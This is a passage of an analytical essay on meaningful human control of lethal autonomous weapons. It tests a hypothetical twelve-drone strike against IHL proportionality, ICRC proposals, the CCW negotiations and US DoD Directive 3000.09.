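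If the ICRC is right, the law already forbids launching the twelve drones into the busy box of 500 vehicles, where about six strikes will hit something other than a launcher. The ICRC also thinks that a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature if its software can change after launch, or if it is a complex swarm whose behaviour a commander cannot reasonably anticipate. That would cover many cases where nobody can foresee how linked drones will affect each other. In all of these cases, the law would already forbid what the tracking and tracing conditions rule out.

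### One attack or twelve

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". That definition doesn't settle whether twelve strikes under one authorization are one attack or twelve, and lawyers disagree.

Whether the whole play or each strike counts as an attack affects proportionality. Suppose a commander judges that destroying one launcher justifies at most two expected civilian deaths. (The law sets no such number.) Nine launchers stand in open fields with nobody near them, and the tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill eight people on average. If the play is a single attack, the commander weighs eight expected deaths against ten launchers, well below the limit of 20. If each strike is an attack, only the tenth is unlawful, because its eight expected deaths exceed the limit of two.

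Counting each strike separately has the opposite weakness, because no single assessment would show the cumulative harm.

Some states insist that attackers should assess the military advantage from the attack as a whole. But Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or a similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. An operator who sends drones into a town therefore cannot treat ten scattered launchers as one target.

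What counts as one attack also determines when a person has to make an assessment. If each strike is a separate attack that begins only when a drone selects its target, a person would have to assess each strike at that point, and a lethal play could not comply. If the whole play is one attack, a single assessment before launch is enough.

The ICRC takes a third position. It regards each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It points out that the treaty rules on mines are similar, because several rules that normally apply to attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine. The operator may therefore make all the judgements in one sitting, but they must cover every strike possible anywhere in the box during the 40 minutes, and any reasonably foreseeable changes.

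That is manageable for ten known launchers in a closed stretch of desert, but practically impossible for 500 moving vehicles, any of which might trigger a strike.

The ICRC's position is close to the tracking condition, since both require the operator to consider how the drones would behave if the facts changed after launch. The tracking condition adds more where a state treats the whole play as one attack. That state could approve the strike beside the flats because the total expected civilian harm is acceptable, even though the drones would strike in the same way whether the flats were full or empty. The drones would fail to respond to a serious reason that was likely to arise.

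### Roorda against Asaro

Peter Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell think a person must make a "near-time" decision to start each attack. Their requirement also depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole play is one attack, an operator who presses "start" a minute before take-off meets the requirement. Asaro and O'Connell clearly want more than that, so they must assume that each strike is a separate attack. Article 36's original phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", depends on the same assumption.

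Mark Roorda looks for control in the targeting process instead. NATO's process begins with the commander's objectives, then moves to choosing targets, matching weapons to them, assigning forces and planning the mission. People can make the important judgements at these stages, even if nobody intervenes when the weapon strikes.

As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report his argument, there is no responsibility gap. Commanders who follow the process properly use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, that is a conscious and culpable decision, and responsibility for the result clearly traces to them.

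Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control from a distance, as Roorda does and Asaro does not. They also agree with Roorda that legal duties help make people answerable, because whether someone can fairly be held responsible depends partly on their recognised role. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can complete every step in good faith and still overestimate the weapon. Such a commander has neither used the weapon where it behaves as intended nor knowingly misused it, so Roorda's two possibilities do not cover the case.

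Asaro's requirement still has a practical advantage, because less can change before the strike if the decision is made shortly beforehand. That matters in a populated area but hardly at all against uncrewed boats far out at sea, so it is better to treat such a decision as one way to meet the tracking condition than as a separate requirement for every weapon.

Speed is also a challenge for Roorda's approach, because an army could shorten its targeting process to a few minutes and still claim to have followed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that the military advantage of reacting faster may influence how much human judgement armies consider acceptable.

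### Four cases

An attack can be lawful or unlawful, and the weapon can be under meaningful human control or not. The table gives an example of each combination for the twelve drones.

| Case | What happens | Lawful? | Under meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful and controlled | The operator has read a forecast of wrong strikes and sends the drones into a closed desert area without civilian traffic. They abort if the link fails and hold fire near anyone on foot. | Yes | Yes, or very nearly |
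| Lawful but uncontrolled | The operator counts 20 vehicles in the box, ten of them launchers, and reads in the official manual that the drones are "95% accurate". The operator takes this to mean 0.6 wrong strikes out of twelve and launches. By luck, the drones hit only launchers. | Probably | No |
| Unlawful but controlled | The commander knows that the clinic is full and deletes its exclusion zone to reach an empty launcher beside it. | No | Yes, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. If the relevant reasons are those of the commander's role, tracing holds but tracking fails. |
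| Unlawful and uncontrolled | The operator launches into the busy box without asking about traffic, and about six strikes hit other vehicles. | No | No |

The second case shows most clearly what the conditions add. The software will flag 0.2 of the ten other vehicles on average, fewer than the operator expected, and there is an 82% chance that it will flag none. Few lawyers would call that risk excessive if the launchers are firing at a city.

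But the operator would have estimated 0.6 wrong strikes however many vehicles were in the box. With 500 vehicles there, the same reasoning would have led the operator to launch and hit about six of them. The operator was lucky that fewer vehicles were present, as well as in the result.

The law applies to the attack that took place. It does not prohibit an operator from being disposed to launch an unlawful attack on another day. The tracking condition covers the operator's decision as well as the drones, and it fails here because the amount of traffic makes no difference to that decision. Tracing also fails, at least if it requires actual understanding, because nobody who accepts responsibility for the launch knows what "95% accurate" means.

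### Is careless authorization already unlawful?

A lawyer could object that the second case does not really exist, because the law already forbids careless launches, whatever their result. This is correct if the operator never counts the vehicles, but the box happens to be quiet and nobody is hurt. The operator has not done everything feasible to verify the targets and, in the ICRC's view, has made an indiscriminate attack by not knowing what could trigger the drones. The launch is unlawful despite its good result, so this operator belongs in the fourth row of the table.

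However, the law is poor at discovering such cases, because launches that kill nobody usually don't prompt an investigation. The Protocol's most serious offences involving attacks on civilians also require that someone acted wilfully and caused death or serious injury. If the operator sent the drones into the quiet box five times, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the software never flagged a civilian vehicle. The army might take the clean record as evidence that the operator was competent, and assign them to the busy box.

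Inspectors could use the tracking and tracing conditions before anything goes wrong, by asking operators what they expect and whether more traffic would change their decision. This is not entirely new, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A thorough review could include the same questions.

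The reply is weaker in the case of the operator who did count the vehicles and relied on the official manual, because this operator took care and made an honest mistake about a badly worded figure. The ICRC says commanders violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks if they use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain in the circumstances. It also accepts that a user can be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, and an official manual may be a reasonable source.

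If courts found it unreasonable to rely on the manual, the second case would become unlawful, and the law would include most of what sub-condition (a) of tracing requires. If they found it reasonable, the same operator might launch into the busy box, kill six drivers and commit no offence. The state might still be at fault for its review or training, but the tracing condition would cover a failure that the law on attacks does not.

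Two other differences do not depend on that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want commanders to see the drones' strikes as their own, but no rule in the table requires this of anyone. The proportionality rule refers only to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether attackers must also count expected harm to wounded or surrendering soldiers near a target. Under the tracking condition, a surrendered crew standing beside the launcher is a strong reason not to strike, whichever lawyers are right.

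Unlike the conditions, the law has a rule for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, though an imprecise one, and states can prosecute people who break it. A commander cannot use the conditions alone to decide whether two expected civilian deaths are too many.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC thinks existing law already imposes strict limits on autonomous weapons, but it wants a treaty that states them clearly and in places goes further. It proposes to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would have to meet these limits:

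- they may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles;
- states would have to limit the duration, area and scale of their use;
- armies may use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- people must be able to supervise them effectively and intervene in time, and the weapons must deactivate or destroy themselves where necessary.

The twelve drones would meet the first limit. A launcher is military by nature, while a lorry that soldiers borrow is a military objective only while they use it for military purposes. Even the quiet box would fail the third limit if any of the ten other vehicles were civilian. The supervision rule would probably prohibit the original play, because the drones fly on after the link fails.

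These limits would forbid some launches that satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions, such as one that poses a tiny, well-understood risk to a single lorry. But the limits are easier to check, since it is simpler for an inspector to establish whether civilians use a road than whether a drone team responds sufficiently to moral reasons.

The proposed ban on targeting people is based largely on the difficulty of recognising who is protected. The ICRC notes that states do not agree on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France, for instance, regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. The ban would not cover drones that target a launcher rather than its crew.

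### The talks in Geneva and New York

States have negotiated mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings in three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its chair said the agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risks, and measures on responsibility (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

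The description matters for lethal plays. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the group's closing session, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A weapon can still fit the description when a person has chosen the class of targets, if the system then decides which objects in that class to attack. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Drones that an operator sends to find "launchers" in a box therefore seem to be covered, but the same drones might not be if the operator sent them against one convoy they had already found.

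Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the elements to keep two safeguards from the draft: only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters, and people can deactivate or neutralise the system. The twelve drones could still divide the launchers among themselves under the first safeguard. The second would be hard to satisfy after the link failed, unless the drones aborted on their own.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, the ICRC called the draft elements a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but regretted that they didn't ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. Austria later told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations.

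States also disagree about the legal effect of the agreed text's wording on control. Türkiye said at the closing session that the references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. On either view, the text would not resolve the case of the operator who trusted the manual.

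The chair's summary of the requirement omits the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion during the final session with a title that refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Some lawyers may not mind the omission. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argued in a 2016 essay that "meaningful human control" had won wide support without agreement on what it required. She saw benefits in a flexible standard for a new technology, but held that states should treat existing humanitarian law as a minimum that every interpretation must meet. Without that minimum, a treaty that required only control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense would allow the weapon of the commander who knowingly breaks the law.

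In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, 66 of them parties to the Convention. But the Convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a mandate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement at the review conference in November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

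The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, which allowed 163 states to call for negotiations in its First Committee in October. Such a resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, and Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the Convention. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief still considers one possible, since the experts may recommend a binding protocol when their two years are up.

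Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons even without a dedicated protocol. Whether that law requires the operator of the twelve drones to understand what "95% accurate" means in a particular box depends on how national authorities and courts interpret it.

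## What the conditions add to Directive 3000.09

Whatever a court might decide about the operator who trusted the manual, an operator in a US unit also has to follow Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons. Several of its clauses deal with the same problems as the tracking and tracing conditions.

### Which version is in force

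Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core had not changed. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, but the additions were mostly clarifications, a flowchart and a working group, with no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

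On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of 4 December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text.

The aggregator site Tech Jack Solutions reported that the update had already happened, but warned that its sources might describe an earlier one. Its page was online by 8 June, three days after the memorandum, so it probably refers to the 2023 version. An unpublished revision may exist, but the January 2023 text is the one that people outside the government can compare with the conditions.

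### A standard for design

The directive's main requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an August 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) takes the standard to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but do not have to control it manually.

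The standard therefore does not require a human decision on each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

An hour spent on the map and the exclusion zones might therefore be enough judgment for a lethal play in a closed stretch of desert, and too little for the busy box of 500 vehicles. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two officers could disagree about the busy box and find nothing in the directive to settle it. The tracking and tracing conditions set no threshold either, but they let the officers check whether the drones would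 act differently if a family stopped beside a launcher, and whether the operator knows to expect about six wrong strikes.

The directive requires only that the weapon *allow* people to exercise judgment. If the authorization screen shows a forecast of wrong strikes and the operator presses "start" without reading it, the weapon still meets the design standard. The operator has probably breached a separate clause, which requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, but an inspection of the weapon alone would not reveal this.

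### Has an operator who names "launchers" selected a target?

The directive defines autonomous weapon systems in the usual way, by their ability to select and engage targets once activated, and adds two related terms:

- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

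The operator of the twelve drones could argue that the play is semi-autonomous because the operator chose the launchers in the box as targets and the drones only find them.

The directive's glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. "Launchers" therefore does not qualify, because it is a type of target.

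Adding the box narrows the order, but the operator still does not know which launchers are inside it, or how many. One could say that those launchers form a discrete group. But if a type and a boundary were enough, ordering the drones to destroy every launcher in a country would also count as selecting a specific target group. The drones running this play are therefore an autonomous weapon system, and the chair of the UN expert group drew a similar distinction.

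The classification decides whether the weapon needs a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Exemptions cover:

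- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does.

The launcher play is an attack that kills people, so none of the exemptions applies. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Even with a waiver, a separate clause would still require the military departments to have lawyers review each weapon.

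### The same drones sent after a convoy

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds a convoy of six launchers, and the operator sends the drones to destroy those six. The launchers are a specific target group that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, "fire and forget" munitions that find their target after launch are semi-autonomous weapons if the users' tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets within the seeker's view are the selected ones.

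How far this limits the drones depends on how quickly they arrive. The convoy drives at 30 km an hour. If the drones arrive after two minutes, it can be at most 1 km away, so they have to search about 3 square kilometres. At the busy box's density of civilian traffic (490 other vehicles in 100 square kilometres), that area holds about 15 other vehicles. If the software wrongly flags 2% of such vehicles on average, it has a 73% chance of flagging none of the 15. If the drones arrive after 20 minutes, the convoy can be 10 km away in any direction. The search area is then about 314 square kilometres, and the software will flag an average of about 31 vehicles that are not launchers.

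After 20 minutes, the operator's selection of six particular vehicles does little to guide the drones, because they cannot tell those six from other launchers or from things that look like launchers. In practice they are searching an area three times the size of the original box for a class of target. A reviewer could reasonably say that procedures like these do not maximise the probability of hitting only the convoy. But the glossary sets no minimum for that probability and no maximum age for the reconnaissance picture.

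The exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. Drones sold with both "destroy this convoy" and "find launchers" options would need the senior review. A manufacturer could avoid the review by removing the second option, without changing the recognition software.

The rule's classification does not depend on how much thought goes into the killing, which has another odd result. If the drones propose each target and the operator approves twelve strikes in twelve seconds, the operator has selected every target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. The lethal play needs that review even if its operator thought for an hour. There is a reason for treating them differently, since the operator who approves strikes could at least refuse one. The judgment standard and the testing rules also apply to both weapons.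 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene.

Some analysts want the next version to address this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, separate from the drone that delivers the warhead. Under that definition, a program that proposes twelve targets for quick approval might need the senior review too. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions but keeping their basic structure.

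The tracking and tracing conditions do not depend on these categories. Neither the drones that chase the convoy nor the drones that search the box respond to surrender, and an operator can misunderstand "95% accurate" in either case.

### Clause by clause

The table sets the directive's main clauses beside the two conditions.

| What the directive requires | Closest condition | What the condition adds |
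|---|---|---|
| Weapons complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator | Tracking | Response to reasons that neither of them had in mind |
| The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, consistent with the commander's and operator's intent | Tracking | A minimum that does not fall when the commander cares less |
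| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, which shows the system's status and which actions the system will perform | Tracing, sub-condition (a) | Knowledge of what this particular launch will probably do |
| Military departments certify operators' training, and review it so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits | Tracing, sub-condition (a) | A requirement on the person behind each launch |
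| People who authorize, direct or operate the weapon use appropriate care and follow the law of war | Tracking in part; tracing, sub-condition (b), in part | Seeing the weapon's strikes as one's own |
| Realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and monitoring once units have the weapon | None | Nothing; tests supply evidence that both conditions need |
| Senior review before development and before fielding | None | Nothing |

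The tracking and tracing conditions have no counterpart to the directive's testing requirement because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define a state that a system should be in, and leave it to others to establish whether it is. Their original wording, that a system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to moral reasons, presupposes some method of demonstration. The directive supplies one by requiring tests, which must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers who took this seriously would fly the drones as a team, and might discover that messages between two drones can lead them to strike a lorry carrying a steel pipe. Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, such as an enemy starting to mount pipes on lorries.

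The review also requires someone to decide whether to approve a weapon. The two conditions include no procedure for rejecting a weapon that fails them, so an army that accepted both would still need one, with named offices and a date before which no money can be released.

The conditions are broader than the directive in one respect, since they apply to any weapon. The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber weapons, so it doesn't cover the anti-personnel mine, which responds to less than any other weapon.

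### Intentions and other reasons

The stop-or-ask clause is the part of the directive closest to the tracking condition. Drones that obey it stop when they would otherwise leave the box or exceed the 40 minutes. If they need an answer from the operator and the link is down, they must end the engagement. But the clause does not require them to stop just because the link has failed, so they can keep striking within the limits the operator set.

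The clause does not protect the lorry driver if the drone classifies the lorry as a launcher. The directive calls such a strike an "unintended engagement", because the operator did not intend the lorry to be a target. But to the software the strike matches the operator's intentions, so nothing triggers a stop. Only testing and a sensible choice of area can reduce such errors. The directive requires them to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which again leaves somebody to judge what level is acceptable.

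Drones can also cause harm when they do exactly what the operator intends. When the commander deletes the clinic's exclusion zone to reach an empty launcher beside it, the drones strike where and when she wants, so the engagement satisfies the stop-or-ask clause. The directive still correctly forbids her attack, because it requires people to follow the law of war as well as requiring weapons to follow people's intentions.

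That division works as long as a person can act. If a launcher's crew surrenders 20 minutes after the link fails, the operator does not know, and the drones can follow only the intention they were launched with. The operator may have complied with every clause of the directive. But if the tracking condition is read as tying reasons to people's roles, the whole system still has to respond to the surrender, whether or not anyone thought of it before launch.

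The directive's phrase "appropriate care" can fairly be read as requiring commanders to foresee that crews sometimes surrender, since a careful commander would do so. But someone who reads the phrase less strictly could also claim to comply, and the text does not settle which reading is right.

### Understanding divided among offices

The directive is full of people who have to know something. Applied to the twelve drones, the work might go like this:

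1. Testers measure how often the software finds launchers and how often it wrongly flags other vehicles.
2. Lawyers review the weapon for consistency with the law of war.
3. The senior officials approve the design, and later the finished drones.
4. A military department certifies that the operator has completed the training.
5. A combatant commander includes the drones in the plan for the mission.
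6. The operator draws the box and presses "start".

Even if everyone does their job properly, the operator can still greatly underestimate the number of wrong strikes, because no one in the process has to multiply the false-alarm rate by the traffic in the operating area that day.

The training clause comes closest to preventing this. Training must ensure that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions. This standard of knowledge is stricter than sub-condition (a), which requires only that somebody was in a position to understand. An instructor who let a trainee leave with the wrong idea of what "95% accurate" means has arguably failed to meet it. But the duty falls on the department that runs the training and concerns operators in general, so the department could have a good programme while some operators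 still launch without understanding the play.

The tracing condition applies the requirement to each strike instead. The directive could adopt this by adding a sentence that bars anyone from authorizing a lethal play without recording how many wrong strikes they expect in the chosen area and accepting responsibility for the launch. A signature would show that somebody had made the estimate, though it would not prove that the operator feels responsible.

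### "Traceable" and tracing

The directive repeats the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence (AI) from 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is easy to confuse with the tracing condition, but it means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.

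An auditor who follows this principle goes from the software back to its data and design records. Someone who applies the tracing condition goes from a strike back to a person. The two can come apart:

| | Records are complete | Records are missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody behind the launch understands it and their own responsibility** | An engineer explains the trial results to the commander, who launches with six wrong strikes in mind | An operator has watched the drones hit lorries in a dozen flights, knows roughly how often it happens, and launches anyway |
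| **Nobody does** | Every training image and test result is in an archive that neither the operator nor the commander has opened | Nobody knows where the software came from or how often it fails |

In the bottom left-hand case, the drones could pass an audit of methods and data but still fail the tracing condition on the strict reading. One can object that "relevant personnel" should include the operator, who then needs an "appropriate understanding". If so, the principle covers part of sub-condition (a), but it still doesn't require anyone to see the strikes as their own.

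The "responsible" principle is closer to sub-condition (b). Under this principle, personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for how the department develops and uses AI. It assigns them responsibility but does not require that they know they have it. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in the October 2026 audit said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets.

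### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The choice of word comes from the people who worked on the directive. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version, as Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) records, and Michael Horowitz directed the office in charge of the 2023 revision. The example of the reflexive button-presser also comes from Horowitz and Scharre.

The button example is central to the American case because someone who only presses a button has control but exercises hardly any judgment. A pilot who launches a homing missile at an aircraft she has identified cannot steer it, but she has made a judgment about that target at that moment. If the moral aim is for a person to make the decision to use force responsibly, a requirement for judgment addresses that aim directly, while a requirement for control might be met by adding buttons, without any more judgment.

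The directive's word "appropriate" can be defended because no single level of human involvement suits every situation. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a staff planning a strike on a depot may have days. A rule written for the depot strike could prevent the crew from defending the ship in time.

But a person can exercise good judgment and still have no influence over what follows. Suppose an operator weighs everything that anyone could know at launch, then loses the link to the drones. Later, a bus that nobody expected enters the box. For the outcome to depend on the operator's reasons, the drones must respond to the bus roughly as the operator would. Tracking requires this, whereas a requirement for judgment alone does not, although the stop-or-ask clause partly does.

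"Meaningful human control" and the directive's "judgment" are closer than the diplomatic quarrel suggests. Like American officials, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand manual control, and their tracing condition does roughly what those officials want from "judgment". The main disagreement is that the directive requires the machine to conform to intentions, while the tracking condition requires it to respond to reasons.

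### What critics object to

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, compared the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive and found that several shortcomings remained. The definition of an autonomous weapon is essentially the same. The new version removes the word "human" before "operator", but this changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. Both versions list ways such weapons can fail, including software errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber-attacks and unforeseen battlefield situations. A critic can fairly ask why a policy that recognizes these risks prohibits no category of autonomous weapon.

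The Pentagon's answer is the tests and the two rounds of approval. How reassuring these are depends on how strictly officials apply them, and outsiders can seldom tell, because the directive does not require the department to publish its decisions. The waiver for "urgent military need" adds to the difficulty, because such a need is most likely to arise in a war, when the drones would also be most likely to meet civilians.

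The directive is also only a policy, so a president can order a new version with a memorandum, as Trump did in June, whereas changing a treaty or a statute takes the agreement of other states or of Congress.

That memorandum partly shows the direction of the next version. It requires the AI systems that the military adopts to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, so the twelve drones stop being controllable the moment the link fails. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This resembles the most permissive reading of the tracking condition, under which anyone's reasons count, since the objectives could be those of the commander who wants to strike beside the clinic. The general requirement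 to follow the law would have to exclude her objectives.

The memorandum also has a section on accountability, and commanders at every level remain accountable for the obligations in it. These obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and do not cover deaths from a mistaken strike.

Another clause, which affects tracing, requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system on its own. If the manufacturer's engineers learned that the enemy had begun to mount pipes on lorries, they could warn the army but could not switch off the launcher play. Whoever is responsible for withdrawing the play must therefore be inside the government and receive the warning.

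### Congress and the targeting doctrine

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, and much of the draft's text on autonomy comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association says the draft emphasises human judgment while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

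Under the draft bill, weapons would still have to be designed so that people can take responsibility for the use of force, but the department would also have to *ensure* that personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment. If an operator pressed "start" without reading the forecast, that would then be evidence that the department had failed in its duty, even if the screen was well designed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not spell out what human judgment looks like, so it remains unclear what the operator would have to do instead.

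Other provisions are more specific, and some would affect the lethal play directly:

- Systems must allow supervision by human operators and include a way to intervene or end the operation, which would be difficult to reconcile with drones that carry on striking after the link fails.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Since each drone destroys itself when it strikes, it would have to transmit its record first.
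- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter for an operator who has been lucky in a quiet box several times running.
- The existing senior review would become a legal requirement, with set criteria for testing.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

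The bill had not become law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and the conflict with Iran. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a joint version. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Its wording may well return, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Reed as next in line to chair the committee.

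The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses drones, and plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is meant to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for certifying operators' training. If the new command trains its own drone operators, the next version of the directive will have to give it this duty explicitly, or there could be no office responsible for certifying their training.

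Directive 3000.09 deals mostly with which weapons the department may build and field, so even a perfect version would do little to govern a given launch. Joint targeting doctrine, which the US military revised in April 2026, covers how commanders choose targets and match weapons to them. The directive makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for fitting autonomous weapons into such doctrine. Joint doctrine is less binding than an order, because commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. But it applies to the people who draw the box, so a rule that they must estimate the wrong strikes before launch would do more there than in the approval papers for the drone.
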